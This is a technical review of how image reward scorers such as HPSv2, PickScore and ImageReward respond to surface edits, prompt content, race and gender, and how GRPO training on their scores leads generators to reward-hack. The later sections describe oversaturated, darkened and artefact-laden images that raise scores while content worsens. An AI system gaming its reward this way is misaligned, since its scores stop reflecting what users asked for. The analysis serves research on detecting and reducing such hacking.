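In the audit, small surface edits change scores while the face and scene stay recognisable. This doesn't show that the scorers ignore content, and Xu explicitly rejects the conclusion that they learn only local statistics. A scorer could also depend heavily on overall composition, which the edits leave intact.

Sensitivity to blur alone does not show whether a reward model relies on surface statistics rather than content. A direct comparison would also require edits to content in the same pictures, such as moving an eye or adding a sixth finger to a hand. If the LAION-Aesthetics score fell by 0.436 points for blur and 2 points for a misplaced eye, few people would say that the model relies on surface statistics. The case that it does would be much stronger if the misplaced eye lowered the score by only 0.05.

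Using the same prompt throughout makes the scores comparable, but it may not fully remove the effect of text, which was Xu's stated aim. A face with rotated hues may match the prompt "a photo" less well than the original does, which would lower its score. The prompt also doesn't specify any content, so a picture can't lose points for showing the wrong person or object. Repeating the test with a specific description of each photograph would show whether the scores then become less sensitive to lightness and blur. LAION-Aesthetics takes no prompt, so the choice of prompt can't affect its results.

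### Photorealism and the LAION corpus audit

Taylor and colleagues studied the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor without editing any images. They examined its ratings of the artworks mentioned earlier (from the online art encyclopedia WikiArt), the web images that LAION released, and 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. They conclude that the predictor "could be more accurately described as a measure of photorealism" than as a measure of aesthetic quality.

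Xu cites this as independent support for the fidelity preference. The museum results make it hard to accept in its plain sense, though.

| Museum department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 21% |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 8% |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 0.7% |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 4% |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0.02% |

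European paintings scored higher than photographs, although a measure of photorealism should rank photographs first. Of the 177 museum images that reached 6.5, only 15 were photographs, compared with 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. Woodblock prints have flat areas of colour and drawn outlines, so their texture is very unlike a photograph's. Many of the museum's photographs are probably old and monochrome, which may have lowered their scores. If so, colour or condition can affect the score more than whether the image is a photograph.

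Subject matter fits the results better. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of the WikiArt images and 73% of those scoring at least 6.5. Taylor and colleagues also looked at 27 sampled images scoring at least 6.5 from the three collections, and all of them showed a natural scene, a city or people. Low-scoring images were mostly of objects, and the museum departments with the lowest median scores contain mostly photographs of artefacts. Applying the 6.5 cut-off to the web collection also changed which groups of people the captions mentioned.

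The training data suggests why the predictor might have picked up such tastes. The 255,530 competition photographs had about 210 ratings each on average. Volunteers using a chat bot generated and rated another 146,372 images, typically with only one rating per image, and the 50 most active people supplied 87% of the ratings. Only eighteen volunteers rated the remaining 26,730 images, which were collected to help the predictor judge pictures containing text. Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, chose the network by looking at its results and weighted the three sources according to his own taste.

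The large share of photographs can't by itself explain the realist bias that Taylor and colleagues attribute to it. The competition entries are all photographs, so being a photograph can't explain why one was rated higher than another. The predictor would learn to favour photographs over other images only if the photographs had higher average ratings than the images from the other sources. From the competition data, it could learn which subjects and lighting photographers admire, and it may score paintings and prints by the same preferences.

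Photorealism is a surface property only if it means camera-like texture, and the corpus audit doesn't support using the label in that sense. The predictor's ratings fit much better with a broader meaning, showing recognisable things as they look in life, which includes semantic content. However, landscapes and city views may also share colours that raise the score.

The agreement Xu finds between the two audits is therefore loose. LAION-Aesthetics's strong response to blur fits a preference for photographic sharpness. But lightening a face by 5 units barely changes how photorealistic it is, and impressionist paintings score very well without fine detail. The predictor may give a blurred photograph a lower score and still rate a painting of a misty harbour highly, in which case its response to sharpness depends on the kind of picture.

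## How scores respond when the content is wrong or different

Besides editing a picture's surface, experimenters can test how scores respond to its content. They can pair a picture that shows the right thing with a more attractive one that shows the wrong thing, and record which scores higher. Or they can keep the surface of two pictures as similar as possible and change only what they show.

The outcome of the first test depends on how wrong the attractive picture is. For example, suppose a toy scorer computes 3m + s, where m is the quality of the content and s is the appeal of the surface. A correct but dull picture (m = 1, s = 0) scores 3. An attractive picture with m = 0.5 and s = 1 scores 2.5 and loses, but one with m = 0.8 and the same s scores 3.4 and wins. How often attractive pictures win therefore depends on the test set as well as the scorer.

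### Prompts that ask for ugly pictures

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested scorers on "anti-aesthetic" pictures, which break the usual conventions of beauty at the user's request. They took 300 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. For each caption, they drew two to four of twelve quality dimensions, such as lighting, colour and detail, and had a language model rewrite the caption to specify poor quality on each. A caption about a pizza could become a request for a blurry, noisy, flat-looking pizza.

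A generator made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption, and each scorer rated both pictures under the rewritten caption. A language model picked the picture that better matched the rewritten caption, and the table shows how often each scorer gave that picture the higher score. MPS is another scorer trained on human preferences, and HPS is the predecessor of HPSv2.

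| Model | Agreement |
|---|---|
| BLIP, no preference training | 96.5% |
| CLIP, no preference training | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

HPSv3 did worse than chance, choosing the clean picture that ignored the request in 62% of pairs. The poster for the same work, *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026), reports that HPSv3 favored the clean picture by 5.9 points. That figure may cover only the pairs HPSv3 got wrong, since an average lead that large across all pairs would be hard to reconcile with HPSv3 choosing the other picture in 38% of them.

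BLIP's result suggests the requests were not too hard to understand. ImageReward starts from BLIP, but its agreement rate was 20 points lower, so preference training probably made its scores depend less on the prompt. HPSv3 starts from a Qwen vision-language model that the comparison doesn't include, so its low result could come from the base model, the preference training or both.

The results may also overstate how well BLIP and CLIP follow the prompt. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that the requested picture was the right answer in nearly every pair, so a model that favoured ugly pictures would have done very well. An experimenter can check for this by also scoring the same pairs under the original caption, which should make a model that follows the prompt switch to the clean picture.

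Both pictures show a pizza, and the prompt asked for blur and noise, so much of what the clean picture gets wrong is its surface. The test compares the image-only part of a score with the prompt-match part, as separated by Su and colleagues, rather than surface with content. A scorer can respond to the request and still choose the clean picture. For example, if the clean picture led by 9 points under the original caption and by 3 under the rewritten one, the request would have cut its lead by 6 points without changing the winner.

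### Faces with the wrong expression

A second experiment by Guo and colleagues comes closer to changing only the content. They generated happy faces with Nano Banana, Google's image generator, and used it to edit each one into sad, angry and fearful versions while trying to keep everything else the same. The scorers then chose between the happy face and an edited version, given a prompt that described the negative emotion.

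HPSv3 correctly chose the angry face in 19% of pairs, the fearful face in 32% and the sad face in 44%, while BLIP did so in 96%, 79% and 95%, respectively. HPSv2 and ImageReward fell in between, at 70% and 55% for anger.

If the edits worked as intended, brightness, contrast and texture hardly differ between the versions, so a general preference for attractive surfaces doesn't explain these results well. A learned preference for smiling people explains them better, and a smile is semantic content. However, the happy face was always the original and the negative face the edited copy. If editing left slight flaws, HPSv3 may have scored the copies lower for that reason. A control edit, such as turning a sad original into a happy copy, would show how much of the effect comes from editing.

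### Scores of real art

HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23 points and Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73. Nano Banana's pictures for the original COCO captions averaged 12.1 with a standard deviation of 2.98, so *The Scream* scored 2.3 standard deviations below their average. Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 artworks from LAPIS, a collection for research on personal taste. Some scorers rated these artworks below the output of early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4.

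These comparisons are weaker evidence than the paired tests. Each artwork had its own machine-written caption, and the human choices used in training don't set a common zero point across prompts, so part of the score gap between *The Scream* and a generated street scene may come from the captions. Generating a conventional picture from the caption of *The Scream* and scoring both images under that caption would avoid this problem.

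The poster adds 2,928 real photographs whose makers deliberately broke the conventions. It gives ImageReward scores for four of them, ranging from −6.37 (a surreal woodland) to −8.64 (a painterly blur). These scores are hard to believe. ImageReward averaged 1.11 on Nano Banana's pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so −8.64 would be more than 14 standard deviations below that average. The poster may have used another scale or named the wrong scorer. Even if the scores are correct, four chosen examples can't establish how ImageReward scores such photographs in general.

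### The reply from average taste

These models are arguably working as intended, since developers trained them to predict what most people choose, and most people like clean, cheerful pictures. Guo and colleagues agree that the behaviour reflects the training objective and isn't a technical failure, but they object to using one average taste to override what a user explicitly requests.

The reply is strongest when the prompt leaves the style open. If someone asks only for "a pizza", the picture most people would choose is a sensible guess. But a request for a blurry pizza states the user's preference, and a scorer that takes the prompt as input should use that preference.

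It is unknown whether the scorers mispredict what people would choose even then, because a language model supplied the right answers and judged only which picture fitted the prompt. Annotators given the same pairs might also have chosen the clean pizza. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues) reports that the HPSv2 annotators were told to put image quality ahead of agreement with the text. If they would have chosen the clean picture, HPSv2 has learned its labels correctly, and the mistake is using those labels to decide what a particular user wants.

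The way developers collect choices may matter here. PickScore, which did much better than HPSv3, was trained on people's choices between images generated from their own prompts, while HPSv3's annotators judged images made from other people's prompts. Guo and colleagues point out that HPSv3's annotators first had to reach 80% agreement with professional artists, and that training used only pairs with more than 95% confidence among annotators. This filtering removes careless votes, but also many pairs on which tastes differ. The two scorers also differ in base model and training images, so this explanation remains a guess.

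Some developers now score human preference and prompt adherence separately. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes its human-preference reward as not explicitly measuring prompt adherence, and adds other scores for requested content and unwanted additions.

### A penalty for detail

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, report that scorers built on CLIP and BLIP give richly detailed pictures low scores, the opposite of what we would expect if the scorers mainly rewarded an attractive surface. They took 800 short prompts, had a language model expand each with fitting details of style, lighting and background, and generated pictures from both versions with six generators. For three of the generators, the table gives the average score for pictures from the short prompts,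 then for pictures from the expanded prompts.

| Scorer | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.336 → 0.309 | 0.340 → 0.326 | 0.333 → 0.326 |
| PickScore | 20.69 → 20.40 | 22.03 → 22.01 | 22.02 → 21.90 |
| HPSv2 | 0.267 → 0.264 | 0.277 → 0.276 | 0.279 → 0.278 |
| ImageReward | 0.188 → −0.078 | 0.955 → 0.914 | 0.982 → 0.967 |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 5.88 → 6.17 | 6.56 → 6.78 | 6.64 → 6.85 |

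The detailed pictures had lower average scores on every scorer that takes the prompt as input, and a higher average on LAION-Aesthetics, which doesn't. But most of the drops are very small. PickScore's drop of 0.022 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo corresponds to a predicted 50.5% chance that a person prefers the plainer picture.

Ba and colleagues blame the way CLIP compares pictures with text. They split the information in a picture v into the part it shares with the text t, written I(v;t), and the extra part that the text doesn't mention, I(v|t). They then approximate the CLIP score as

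CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v;t) / √(I(t) × [I(v;t) + I(v|t)])

Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information and a picture shows all of them. If the picture also contains 5 units of extra detail, its score is 4 / √(4 × 9) = 0.67. With 12 units of extra detail, the score drops to 4 / √(4 × 16) = 0.5, even though the picture still shows everything the prompt asked for.

The formula is more an analogy than a derivation. CLIP computes the angle between two learned vectors, and that angle need not follow a ratio of information. The formula also can't fully explain the results, since ImageReward doesn't compare two separate vectors in this way and its scores dropped too. A looser version is more plausible, in which training on captions teaches a network which text belongs to which picture, and a picture full of unmentioned things fits a short caption less well than a plain picture does.

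In either version, the penalty depends on how the picture relates to the text. This contradicts the simplest surface-statistics account, in which more texture and sharper detail always raise the score. The rise in the LAION-Aesthetics score fits that account better, although the added backgrounds and lighting change the content as well as the texture. For scorers that take a prompt, a gain in the image-only part of the score may partly cancel a loss in the prompt-match part. The HPSv2 result fits this explanation. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, its score fell by about 0.001, while the CLIP score, which is the same kind of unscaled similarity, fell by 0.014.

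Another test in the paper shows how limited the penalty is. Ba and colleagues took pairs of pictures from Pick-a-Pic in which a user had chosen one over the other, and added a third that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had made from an expanded prompt. They assumed people would like the third picture best. The first column below shows how often the scorer agreed with the user's choice, and the second shows how often it rated the new picture above the chosen one.

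| Scorer | Agrees with the user's choice | Prefers the new detailed picture |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 50.9% | 77.8% |
| ICT | 64.7% | 100% |
| HP | 65.0% | 100% |

PickScore and HPSv2 scored the new, detailed picture higher in over 70% of pairs, so they don't penalize detail in general. That picture also came from a stronger generator than most of the Pick-a-Pic images, and this advantage probably outweighed any small penalty for detail.

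The last two rows are the paper's own scorers. ICT, short for "image-contained-text", is a CLIP model that Ba and colleagues retrained with a ceiling on its target scores. Its target for a picture I and a short prompt P is

C(I, P) = min(CLIP(I, P) / θ, 1)

Once the similarity reaches the threshold θ, the target stays at 1, so further detail can't lower it. The new detailed picture always gets a target of 1. HP ("high preference") takes only the picture as input and learns to rank the detailed picture above the user's choice, and the user's choice above the rejected picture. The combined scorer multiplies ICT by HP, so a picture scores well only if both scores are high.

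Their perfect results in the last column don't show that either scorer measures quality, because all the detailed pictures came from one generator and the networks could have learned to recognise its style. On real human choices, both were about ten points less accurate than PickScore. Better evidence comes from a study in which ten people compared pictures for 300 prompts. They preferred pictures from a generator trained against HP to those from the untrained generator 70.9% of the time, and to those from a version trained against PickScore 61.7% of the time.

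### Separate attributes of quality

An overall score can agree with people's judgements while missing a specific fault. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) had more than 40 AI researchers compare pictures from 14 generators. The researchers judged aesthetics, artefacts, anatomy, composition, presence of the requested objects, and style, then gave an overall verdict. PickScore's overall verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.50, those of GPT-4o (a general-purpose model from 2024) at 0.46, and those of HPSv2 and ImageReward at 0.40.

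People's overall verdicts correlated strongly with every attribute except whether the requested objects were present. Training a scorer only on verdicts like these would do little to make it penalize missing objects. The correlation may be weak partly because modern generators usually include the requested objects, so there are few pairs where their presence could decide the choice. GPT-4o's ratings of the separate attributes were much less closely linked to each other than people's were, so similar overall verdicts can rest on different judgements.

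Parthasarathy and colleagues then tested single attributes with pictures for which they controlled the correct answer. For anatomy, they rendered a three-dimensional human body, with normal joint angles in half the pictures and impossible ones in the other half. For composition, they placed one household object beside or above another, and the model being tested had to classify a stated direction as correct or incorrect. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on both tests.

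| Rater | Anatomy | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Human evaluator | 78.2% | 99% |
| Best model trained on the task | 57.6% | 91.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.0% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 51.6% | 75.2% |

The general-purpose models scored close to chance on anatomy. They often rejected normal but energetic poses, such as a person kicking a football. Having them write down the joint angles first didn't help, although the angles were reasonable. Training on thousands of anatomy examples raised accuracy only to 57.6%, whereas training on composition nearly closed the gap with people. This suggests that the networks represent where objects are relative to each other much better than whether a body can hold a given pose.

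Parthasarathy and colleagues didn't run PickScore, HPSv2 or ImageReward on these tasks, because those scorers give only an overall number. The general-purpose models they tested all date from 2024, so current ones may do much better. The result is still relevant to HPSv3, whose base model comes from the same period. The tasks also used rendered bodies seen by a fixed camera, and the extra fingers and merged limbs in generated pictures may be easier or harder to spot.

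### Scores that track race, gender and occupation

A test of social bias provides the clearest evidence that scorers respond to semantic content. Abdel Magid and colleagues used three sets of matched pictures in which people differ mainly in race or gender. They scored the pictures under prompts such as "A photo of a nurse", put each model's scores on a common scale, and used regression to estimate how much the scores changed with race, gender and the combination of the two.

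Of the 30 prompts with the widest gender gaps, an average of 27.4 named an occupation. Scorers tended to rate pictures of women higher for jobs held mostly by women in the United States, and pictures of men higher for jobs held mostly by men. However, pictures of men also scored higher for a substantial number of majority-female jobs, while the reverse didn't happen for majority-male ones.

A liking for certain colours or textures can't produce this result on its own. Compare the same two pictures under two prompts:

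[r(woman, "nurse") − r(man, "nurse")] − [r(woman, "handyman") − r(man, "handyman")]

The image-only part of each score appears in both brackets and cancels. The rest depends on how each word relates to the two pictures. The scorer must have learned to connect "nurse" with something that distinguishes pictures of women from pictures of men.

The results on race are less clear. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked images of white people highest and Asian people lowest for both flattering prompts and unflattering ones such as "dishonest". Because the ranking stayed the same across prompts, it could come from the part of the score that depends only on the image. The matched pictures also differ in small ways, such as earrings, facial hair and background, which could affect the scores. Skin lightness alone is unlikely to explain HPSv2's ranking, since Xu's audit found that changing it barely changed that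 model's scores.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also optimised pictures for each scorer's score with ReNO, which adjusts a generator's starting noise. They began with noise that produced a person of a known demographic group under a neutral prompt such as "photo of a doctor working at a hospital", and classified the person again after optimisation. As a control, they optimised pictures for a reward that depends only on fine detail and uses no training data. The table averages the results for people who started out as Asian, Black or Latino.

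| Reward | Classified as white afterwards |
|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |
| PickScore | 21.0% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 19.9% |
| Fine detail only | 19.6% |

HPSv2 and ImageReward shifted the apparent race of far more people towards white than the control did. PickScore and LAION-Aesthetics did so about as often as the control, so those particular shifts may come from optimisation itself. But both changed apparent race in other directions more often than the control did. Of the people who started out white, 78% kept that label under PickScore and 64% under LAION-Aesthetics, compared with 90% under the control. The control measures only fine detail, but *Bias at the End of the Score* says it maximised detail while its supplement says it penalised it, so it is unclear which was done. The classification assigns each picture to the group of real faces it most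 resembles according to CLIP, so a change in lighting or style could alter the label without an equally clear change in the person.

By contrast, when prompts asked for full-body photographs of women or men in everyday situations, optimising for PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual, by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

### Semantic sensitivity and sound judgement

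A scorer that responds to semantic content can still score it incorrectly. A man in a hospital uniform satisfies "a photo of a nurse" as well as a woman does, so two equally good pictures should get the same score. The scorer instead relies on a pattern in its training data, where pictures and texts about nurses usually involve women. This is the same kind of shortcut as preferring saturated colours, but it involves people and occupations. The effect was somewhat weaker in the collection that showed uniforms and workplaces, which gave better evidence of the occupation.

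Facial attractiveness is another example. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) used edits to 100 base faces to produce 16,000 pictures covering 40 attributes. Attractiveness correlated with the scores of PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3, and the paper attributes the pattern to preference training because it didn't appear in CLIP. The paper acknowledges that some attributes may have been easier to edit cleanly. If the pattern is real, it is harder to call an error than the nurse example, because people may well choose pictures with attractive faces, and a model of their choices should then do the same. But the score would be wrong as a measure of whether a generator drew the requested scene correctly.

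A good scorer should therefore respond to some differences in content and ignore others. Two sets of image pairs can test this. In the first, one image gets something in the prompt wrong or shows something impossible, such as a missing mug or a knee that bends forwards, so the margin between the scores should be large. In the second, the images differ in something the prompt leaves open, such as a nurse's gender, so the margin should be close to zero. If the margins are as large in the second set as in the first, the scorer is responding to differences in content regardless of whether they make the picture wrong.

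## What image generators learn when trained on these scores

A scorer's sensitivity to colour or detail affects users once a developer trains a generator on the scores. Training repeats the same selection over many updates, and each update adds to the shifts made by earlier ones. A difference too small to notice in a single comparison can therefore change every picture the generator makes.

### From small score gaps to full-sized updates

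Many recent experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method borrowed from work on language models. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, and the scorer rates each of them. The algorithm then turns each score r_i into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Finally, it adjusts the generator so that images with positive advantages become more likely and images with negative advantages become less likely.

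Suppose four images score 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283, which are realistic values for HPSv2. Their mean is 0.2815 and their standard deviation is 0.00112, so the best image has an advantage of (0.283 − 0.2815) / 0.00112 = 1.34. The others get 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If the gaps were a hundred times larger, with scores from 0.280 to 0.580, the advantages would be the same, because the standard deviation would also be a hundred times larger. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a nearly identical example with CLIP scores in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*. They argue that dividing by the standard deviation gives noise in the scorer as much influence as a real difference in quality.

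In a simple model, training shifts a surface property such as saturation in proportion to its correlation with the score. Suppose the images for a prompt vary in saturation with a standard deviation of τ, and saturation has a correlation of ρ with the score. If an update multiplies each image's probability by 1 + ηA, where η is a small step size and A is the image's score standardized across the prompt's images, the average saturation rises by ηρτ. The number of points the scorer gives for extra saturation affects this rise only through ρ.

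For example, suppose differences in saturation spread a group's scores by 0.0005 and all other differences spread them by 0.0010, both measured as standard deviations. The correlation is then 0.0005 / √(0.0005² + 0.0010²) = 0.45. With η = 0.02, a hundred updates raise average saturation by about 0.9τ, if ρ and τ stay constant. If the spread from other differences falls to 0.0001, because the images have become equally good or because the scorer doesn't detect how they differ, the correlation rises to 0.98. The same hundred updates then raise saturation by almost 2τ, even though saturation affects the scores no more than before. The KL penalty for departing from the original generator slows this drift, but it doesn't distinguish stronger colour from better anatomy.

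Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the magnification of small score gaps an "illusory advantage" and blame it for much of the reward hacking in GRPO training. However, dividing by the standard deviation of a group's scores scales all the group's advantages by the same factor, so the scorer still determines which images in the group an update favours. If saturation has no correlation with the score, the model predicts no average drift in saturation, however much GRPO magnifies the gaps.

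### Four rewards for Janus-Pro

Hong and colleagues compared the effects of different rewards on Janus-Pro, an open model that both interprets and generates images. They trained it for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards:

- HPSv2, which the paper calls HPS
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that rewards images in which it finds the requested objects
- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
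- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together

During training they tracked these three scores and five others.

| Reward | What rose | What fell | Typical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | HPSv2, aesthetic score | object and prompt-match scores | vivid, oversaturated |
| Grounding DINO | its own score | HPSv2, aesthetic and technical quality scores | simple scenes centred on an object |
| ORM | its own score | HPSv2, aesthetic and technical quality scores | simple scenes centred on an object |
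| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO | steadier, more moderate gains | no clear pattern | still oversaturated |

The published curves for HPSv2 stop at step 1,200 because the metrics began to collapse soon after. PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore (another measure of prompt match) did not rise consistently under any reward.

The rise in the aesthetic score under HPSv2 is weak evidence of better images, because both scorers build on CLIP and may both score strong colour highly. Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate images from the trained models on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings for the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro, where higher is better.

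| Reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| ORM | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

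The 7B model trained on HPSv2 is the clearest case of reward hacking here. GPT-4o rated its images as more attractive after training, but less realistic and slightly less faithful to the prompt. The 1B model improved on all three ratings under every reward. It started from a much lower level, so training could oversaturate its images and still make them better overall. The same scorer can therefore improve a weak generator overall but make a stronger one's images less realistic.

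### Structural errors that scorers miss

Under all four rewards, the sample images also contained structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues describe these artefacts as a universal form of reward hacking in this kind of training.

There is stronger evidence that training fails to remove artefacts than that it causes them. None of the four rewards meaningfully raised a separate measure of freedom from artefacts. But a generator that already made duplicated limbs would keep making them if its reward didn't penalise them, and the 1B model's realism ratings rose under every reward.

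Hong and colleagues tested the scorers more directly, using 202 pairs of images. Each pair had two images for the same prompt, one that people judged clean and one that they judged flawed. The researchers counted how often each scorer gave the clean image the higher score, with ties worth half a point.

| Scorer | Accuracy | Clean image higher | Flawed image higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
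| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 86 | 24 | 92 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| HPSv2 | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| Aesthetic Score | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |
| ArtifactReward | 0.80 | 161 | 39 | 2 |

HPSv2 scored within the range expected from guessing. Aesthetic Score, the CLIP-based aesthetic predictor, scored worse than guessing, by a margin not easily explained by chance. ImageReward did clearly better than either, so at least one preference scorer is sensitive to these errors.

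The accuracy column doesn't show how often each scorer tied. Grounding DINO and ORM gave most pairs equal scores, so training on their scores would often not push a generator towards either image. When they did score the images differently, they were right about three quarters of the time. Aesthetic Score never tied, so it would push the generator towards the flawed image more often. Its scores may reflect other differences within the pairs, such as colour or the amount of detail, because the images share a prompt but not a composition.

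Small errors of this kind can matter under GRPO. For the prompt "a wooden table and a fabric hat", HPSv2 scored the flawed image 0.2893 and the clean one 0.2878. In a group of these two images, the gap of 0.0015 would give the flawed image an advantage of 1 and the clean image −1.

ArtifactReward, in the last row, is the paper's own remedy. It prompts Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, to say whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Hong and colleagues refined the question without retraining the model, using an automatic search that finds errors, rewrites the question in response and keeps the best versions. About 200 labelled images guided the search. If those images overlap with the 202 test pairs, the accuracy of 0.80 is an overestimate.

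Adding ArtifactReward to the training reward raised GPT-4o's realism ratings in every case.

| Original reward | Realism without → with ArtifactReward, 1B | Realism without → with ArtifactReward, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.47 → 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.52 → 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.57 → 0.65 |

For the models trained on HPSv2 alone, aesthetics ratings fell from 0.61 to 0.55 for the 1B version and from 0.65 to 0.58 for the 7B version. Hong and colleagues attribute this to less exaggerated colour. The final question also mentions irregular lighting and anything else that could affect realism, so the added reward probably penalises unnatural surfaces as well as broken structure. We can't tell from the gains in realism how much each penalty contributed.

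### Oversaturation and darkening in FLUX.1-dev

Wang and colleagues found that two scorers changed the same generator in different ways. They trained FLUX.1-dev, a much larger open generator, with groups of eight images that all started from the same noise. Sharing the starting noise tends to make the images in a group alike, and small surface differences have the most influence when images are alike.

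During training on HPSv2, the score kept rising while sample images began to collapse around step 160, with severe oversaturation. With UnifiedReward, the score also rose steadily, but the images drifted more gradually towards an unnaturally dark style. The table compares the trained models on two tests of content and three scorers not used in training. UniGenBench uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether images contain what is specified in 600 prompts. GenEval checks objects, colours, counts and positions.

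| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 + CLIP | 61.8 | 64.9 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |

All three outside scorers rated the HPSv2-trained model above the original, although it did worse on both content tests. PickScore's gain of 0.20 corresponds to a predicted 55% chance that a person would prefer the trained model's image. A developer who used these scorers to check for reward hacking would have concluded that training had worked. Gemini's verdicts are a better but imperfect check, matching the majority of five human annotators on 83% of 400 sampled checks.

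The UnifiedReward result is harder to classify because training made the model better at producing the requested content but also made its pictures too dark. A single overall score can hide this combination.

Wang and colleagues suggest that HPSv2 caused hacking sooner because its scores vary less within a group. A smaller spread can't fully explain this, because the two scorers use different units and dividing by the standard deviation removes them. The important quantity is the share of the spread within a group that reflects real differences in quality, which a standard deviation alone doesn't measure.

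### What pairwise win rates change

Wang and colleagues' solution, Pref-GRPO, replaces scores with comparisons. A separate model, UnifiedReward-Think, compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. FLUX.1-dev trained this way didn't drift into oversaturation or darkness during the experiment. Its UniGenBench score rose to 69.5 and its GenEval score to 70.5.

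Pref-GRPO argues that win rates help because they spread images between 0 and 1 instead of bunching them together. But it divides the win rates by their own standard deviation, which removes this benefit. In the earlier example, scores of 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283 become win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. After the division, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as those computed from the original scores.

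Win rates limit the advantage of an image that scores far above the rest. If the best image scored 0.293 instead of 0.283, its advantage computed from scores would rise from 1.34 to 1.72, but its win rate would still be 1 and the advantage computed from that would stay at 1.34. In a group of eight with a clear ranking and no ties, advantages computed from win rates cannot exceed 1.53, whereas those computed from scores can be as high as 2.65. An occasional image with extreme colour or darkness therefore gets a smaller advantage, which may be why the drift slows down.

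Converting scores to win rates doesn't change their order, though. If a scorer consistently ranks the darker of two images higher, the darker image also has the higher win rate, so the generator still learns to make darker images. Win rates can delay this kind of reward hacking, but they don't correct the scorer's preference that causes it.

Wang and colleagues tested this by converting UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates. The dark style became much weaker in the sample images, so the change of objective matters. But this version scored 64.3 on UniGenBench, only 0.7 points higher than the version trained on the raw scores. The remaining 5.1-point gain came from replacing the scores with UnifiedReward-Think's comparisons, so the improvement in content comes mainly from the better judge.

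The method tolerates some errors by that judge. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the comparisons at random, the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. Random reversals are a mild test, because they favour bright images as often as dark ones. A consistent bias would add up over training.

Sun and colleagues keep the scores but change how the algorithm weighs them. They raise each score's difference from its group mean to a power greater than one, then divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch rather than that of each group. With a power of two, a tenfold larger difference has a hundredfold larger effect, so near-ties hardly influence training.

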